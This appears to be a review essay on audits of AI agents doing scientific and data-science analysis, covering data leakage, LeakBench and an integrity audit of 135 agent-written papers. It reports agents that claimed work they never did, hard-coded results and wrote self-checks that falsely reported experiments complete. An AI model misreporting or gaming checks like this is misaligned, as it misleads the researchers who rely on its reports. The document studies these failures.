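The ninth estimate, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard errors too low. The agent reported that its selection kept different shares of collisions at different energies and that it had corrected for this imperfectly. If all nine estimates and their uncertainties were sound, the chance that any of them would be this far off would be below 1%. The comparison value was also ALEPH's own, so the two estimates probably share many collisions, in which case they should agree more closely than independent estimates would.

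The agents could also have known most of the answers, which blinding the data does not prevent. The ALEPH agents could search the experiment's papers, and the famous values were probably in the base model's training data.

In the Higgs analysis, the agent's first fit to all the data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The fit let the largest background vary by an arbitrary 35%, although the agent had already measured that background separately. The agent then used the measurement in the fit, and the estimate rose from 0.34 to 1.20. This was a better method, but the agent adopted it after seeing a low result, which blinding is meant to prevent. Both estimates agree with the published value, so the comparison does not show which is more accurate.

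Repeating the Higgs analysis with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 gave different estimates, one of them negative, but each model had only one run, and the uncertainties are wide enough that all the estimates are compatible. JFC is good evidence that agents can complete a standard analysis in about ten hours, but the evidence that their results are accurate is much weaker.

### Failures of method in 220 data science tasks

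An October 2026 study examined methods directly on 220 data science tasks. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a news item with two AI-written summaries of the study, reports that most solutions contained at least one methodological failure, even with stronger models and more complex harnesses. Its examples are data leakage, badly designed validation and mistakes in field-specific methods. The item gives no rates for individual models or harnesses.

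Without those rates, the finding does not rule out that harnesses make a difference. If 90% of solutions from a simple harness and 55% from a complex one contained a failure, most solutions would be faulty in both cases, but the complex harness would be much better. The share of solutions with at least one failure also rises quickly with the number of checks. An agent that fails each of ten independent checks 7% of the time would have at least one failure in 52% of its solutions (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

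SnipVote also reports that solutions with leakage tended to have higher accuracy. The tasks could explain part of this correlation, because a table with a very informative forbidden column makes both leakage and high accuracy more likely. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) provides better evidence by comparing leaking and clean versions of the same analysis, with the same data, split, type of model and performance measure. Scores rose most when the leak involved the correct answers or reused the test cases, which fits Roth's finding that rescaling before the split hardly matters. Duplicate records inflated scores most for random forests, while using the test data to choose variables inflated them more for logistic regression.

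A leak can raise the final score or only the agent's own estimate, depending on who does the scoring and with what data. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) compared the performance that agents claimed for their predictions of 20-day returns with their actual score on new data. Some agents tested their models on randomly chosen periods. Neighbouring periods share most of their 20-day outcomes, so these models were tested on nearly the same outcomes they had been trained on, which raised the agents' estimates without improving their actual scores. In 26 of 28 such runs, the claimed performance exceeded the actual score by more than 0.2.

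### Predicting deaths with information from after admission

Testing on new data does not expose every leak, because the new records may contain the same forbidden information. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that predict which hospital patients will die. In one task, the model must predict when the patient arrives, but the table comes from completed stays. It therefore also lists each patient's length of stay, procedures and later complications, none of which a doctor knows at admission. A test on other patients from the same table will look excellent, because their records include this information too.

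Bao and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic admissions in which about 8% of patients die. The table shows AUPRC, which reflects how many of the patients a model ranks as high-risk actually die. A random ranking would score about 0.08.

| Baseline model | All its inputs | Without information from after admission |
|---|---|---|
| Careless model | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression without leaks | 0.33 | 0.33 |
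| Expert-designed model | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A competition that ranked models by the first column would pick the careless model, even though logistic regression is better without the forbidden inputs. The leak barely changed the AUC, so EDM-ARS's rule against very high AUCs could easily miss it.

The researchers then let language models choose the inputs themselves. The table shows how many of ten runs used forbidden information.

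| Condition | DeepSeek-chat (August 2026) | GPT-4o (August) | DeepSeek Flash (September) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about timing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Instruction to predict at admission | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback from a deterministic check | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The result in the first row is partly due to the task, because nobody had told the models when the prediction was due. A simple search program without a language model, which keeps adding whatever improves the score, also chose forbidden inputs. Still, a careful analyst would have asked what information is available at admission. With the two newer models, one sentence of domain knowledge seems to be enough to prevent leaks, though ten runs without a leak are still compatible with a leak rate of up to 26% (95% confidence). A chat version of Claude Fable 5.1 used no forbidden information under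 either condition.

The deterministic check traces each input back to its source columns. It still worked when the forbidden columns were renamed, whereas a filter that searched for suspicious names failed. It also rejects inputs of unknown origin, which is useful because one agent had hidden the length of stay or the procedures inside an undocumented "risk score". However, the check needs a correct list of what information is available at admission, and clinicians have not yet validated LeakBench's list.

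### 135 papers by nine agents

LeakBench tests for a few known faults. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a broader audit. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also listed the requirements a good follow-up would have to meet. Each of nine agents wrote a follow-up to every paper, using the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of requirements. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers could restart an agent up to five times to check and improve its work.

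To find defects, another agent running on GPT-6 Astra read each paper together with its code and logs and answered specific questions, such as whether the reported numbers matched the logs. It did this four times, and a paper passed a question if at least three of the answers were favourable. A paper that failed any question failed the integrity check.

| Base model | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity questions passed |
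|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% |

In all, 114 papers failed, most of them with several defects. Ninety did not match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 reported work that the agent had never done. Test data had influenced the development of the method in 23, and two presented results that the agent had typed into the code rather than computed. No paper met all of the scientists' conditions.

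The 114 papers failed mostly because of poor reporting, so the figure is not a count of wrong scientific conclusions. The strict rule alone does not explain it either, since 104 papers would still fail if they could pass by satisfying 90% of the integrity questions.

The choice of judge affects the figure more. GPT-6 Astra, which came first, judged its own papers. *Beyond fabrication*, which seems to use the same 135 papers, tried a second judge on a sample. The second judge ranked the developers' models in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Even so, six of the nine agents failed about a third or more of the questions, and a moderately more lenient judge would probably not overlook that many failures.

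Lee and colleagues also showed some of the papers to the original scientists without naming the agents. The automatic judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It also agreed with 83% of their criticisms about major weaknesses, counting only those that its questions covered. These figures measure how well the judge detects faults that a scientist sees, but not how often it objects to sound work. The scientists judged the papers rather than the logs, so the integrity results have less human support than the results on scientific quality.

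The researchers inspected the full records of 64 runs themselves. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods in two settings but scheduled them in only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished. Because the program took its list from the schedule instead of the original plan, it repeated the omission and reported 41 of 41 experiments complete when four were missing.

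In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote this down or settled for less instead of trying again. JFC's agents often did the same. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found cases in which an agent judged correctly but did not act on its judgement. For agents like these, a reviewer that only points out problems would add little, and a rule that blocks the next step until someone fixes them might do more. JFC has such a rule for serious problems, but some remained in the final reports.

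### What the final manuscript leaves out

A reader of the finished paper would probably not have noticed the four missing experiments. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), Luo and colleagues measured this difficulty using AI-written studies, about half of which had hidden flaws. Auditors with only the manuscript judged 53.7% of cases correctly, hardly better than chance. With the code and other records, they judged 81.5% correctly.

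AI reviewers do better when an error is visible in the text. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In all seven that no system found, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. He did not count false alarms.

Audits can be difficult even when the records are available. In *Beyond fabrication*, most of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agent's files, but the resulting paper attached them to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would accept almost all of them. The researchers therefore built a checker that traces each number to the specific result it is supposed to describe. The checker is usually right when it confirms a claim, but it fails to confirm many claims that a person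 can trace, so an unconfirmed number is a reason to look further rather than proof of an error.

### Misunderstanding the data

An audit of the records can confirm that an agent did what it reported, but the agent may still have misunderstood its data. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 bioinformatics tasks that experts had derived from published research. According to Together AI, a company that took part in the work, the researchers drew 50 failed runs for each model and type of task and gave each run one main cause. On the bioinformatics tasks, 85 to 96% of these failures, depending on the model, were attributed to domain grounding, which means misinterpreting a concept from the field or misusing the field's specialised software. On general data analysis, the main causes were gaps in statistical knowledge and poor planning.

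These are shares of the failures, not error rates, and a run with several faults counted only once. The tasks were also meant to require knowledge of the field, so it is unsurprising that a lack of it caused most failures. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) found a similar pattern in the reuse of neuroscience data. Agents rarely failed because the code crashed, and more often because they chose a wrong procedure or misunderstood what the data meant. Both studies suggest that domain modules could help, but neither measured how many of these failures a module would prevent. *Neurodata Without Boredom* recommends publishing working analysis code with the data, which would show an agent how the original researchers interpreted each variable.

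Nie and colleagues also found that agents could answer many questions in older benchmarks without seeing the data. Performance on QRData, a set of questions about statistics and causality, fell by only 40.5% without the files. A model may recall the answer or guess it from the wording. In their own version of the benchmarks, they removed every question that at least three of five models could answer without the data. Without this step, a benchmark could make an analysis look sound when the agent had barely used the data.

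### Newer models, hard tasks and missing human baselines

These results may soon be partly out of date, because newer models avoid some of the errors. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* on 11 of 15 papers, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed on none. In the financial study, agents running on Claude Sonnet used the leaking test in 18 of 35 runs, those on Opus in five and those on Fable in none, although Fable cost 15 times as much per run as Sonnet. But newer models still make some errors unless instructed otherwise. When given no instruction about timing, GPT-6 Astra chose forbidden hospital data in all ten runs.

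Researchers designed these tasks to be hard, which is a good explanation for why the agents missed the scientists' targets and left out paperwork. The tasks required records such as a timestamped plan and a log of failed attempts, and 128 of the 135 submissions lacked some required file or record. Difficulty is a weaker excuse for false reports, because an agent that cannot finish an experiment can report that, and the instructions told the agents that every number had to match a log. Average failure rates from such hard tasks will still overstate how often agents fail on routine analyses like those in JFC.

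These audits lack a human baseline because none of them gave people the same tasks and then checked their code and logs with the same questions. Papers by human researchers also contain leakage, and many would probably fail a rule that disqualifies a paper for a single mismatch with its code. The audits therefore show that agents' work needs checking, but not that it is less reliable than people's.

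There are a few partial comparisons of agents with people. Moreno and colleagues cite Collider-Bench, in which agents had to reproduce published searches for new particles and none reliably did better than a physicist working with an agent. Nie and colleagues tested agents on competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. In the hard competitions, over 60% of the agents' entries were valid, but almost none would have won a medal, though most human entrants don't win one either.

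### Whether a more complex harness gives a more valid method

These studies involve many different harnesses, but few of them isolate what the harness contributed.

| Source | What varied | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno and colleagues | Three base models in JFC, one run each | Not tested |
| SnipVote, on the 220 tasks | Models and harnesses | Compared, but the item gives no rates |
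| Bao and colleagues | An instruction, a warning or a deterministic check | Tested, ten runs per condition |
| Lee and colleagues | Model and harness together | Observed only |
| Nie and colleagues | Models in one standard harness | Held constant |

In *Into the Unknown*, the models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) each ran in their own developer's harness, while GLM-5.3 ran in another developer's. GPT-6 Astra might have done better or worse in Anthropic's harness, and comparing run times can't replace testing it there. On the same paper, the agents that took longest tended to score lower, but the slowest agents were also among the weakest. For any one agent, longer runs were neither better nor worse.

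Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) compared four harnesses and four models by having agents reproduce the results of 48 social-science papers. The agents recovered most of the published results, but success varied considerably with the model, the harness and the paper. Because a published paper already contains a method, this mostly tests whether an agent can carry one out. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the systems differed most in how often they crashed, issued broken commands or failed to save files. Other execution faults were more evenly spread across systems. This suggests that a better harness helps an agent finish, but it doesn't show that the agent will choose a more valid method.

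The best evidence that a harness can improve the method comes from small, specific additions. In LeakBench, a deterministic check removed the forbidden inputs, and with current models one sentence about timing did the same. In the financial study, when the prompt prescribed a test that kept neighbouring periods apart, no claim exceeded the actual score by more than 0.049. Each addition contains knowledge about one mistake that a designer has to anticipate. Adding more agents does not by itself supply that knowledge.

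The results for Claude Opus 4.8 do not show whether complex harnesses reduce errors, because the tasks and the checks differed between harnesses. Inside JFC, which supplies instructions and reviewers, the agents mostly repeated well-known measurements, and their estimates mostly matched published values. In Anthropic's standard harness, the tasks for *Into the Unknown* required new research, and all 15 of the model's papers failed the integrity check. Nobody has applied that check to JFC's reports, but other researchers could, since the code and reports are public. They could also run Opus 4.8 on JFC's measurements without the reviewers and count the errors.
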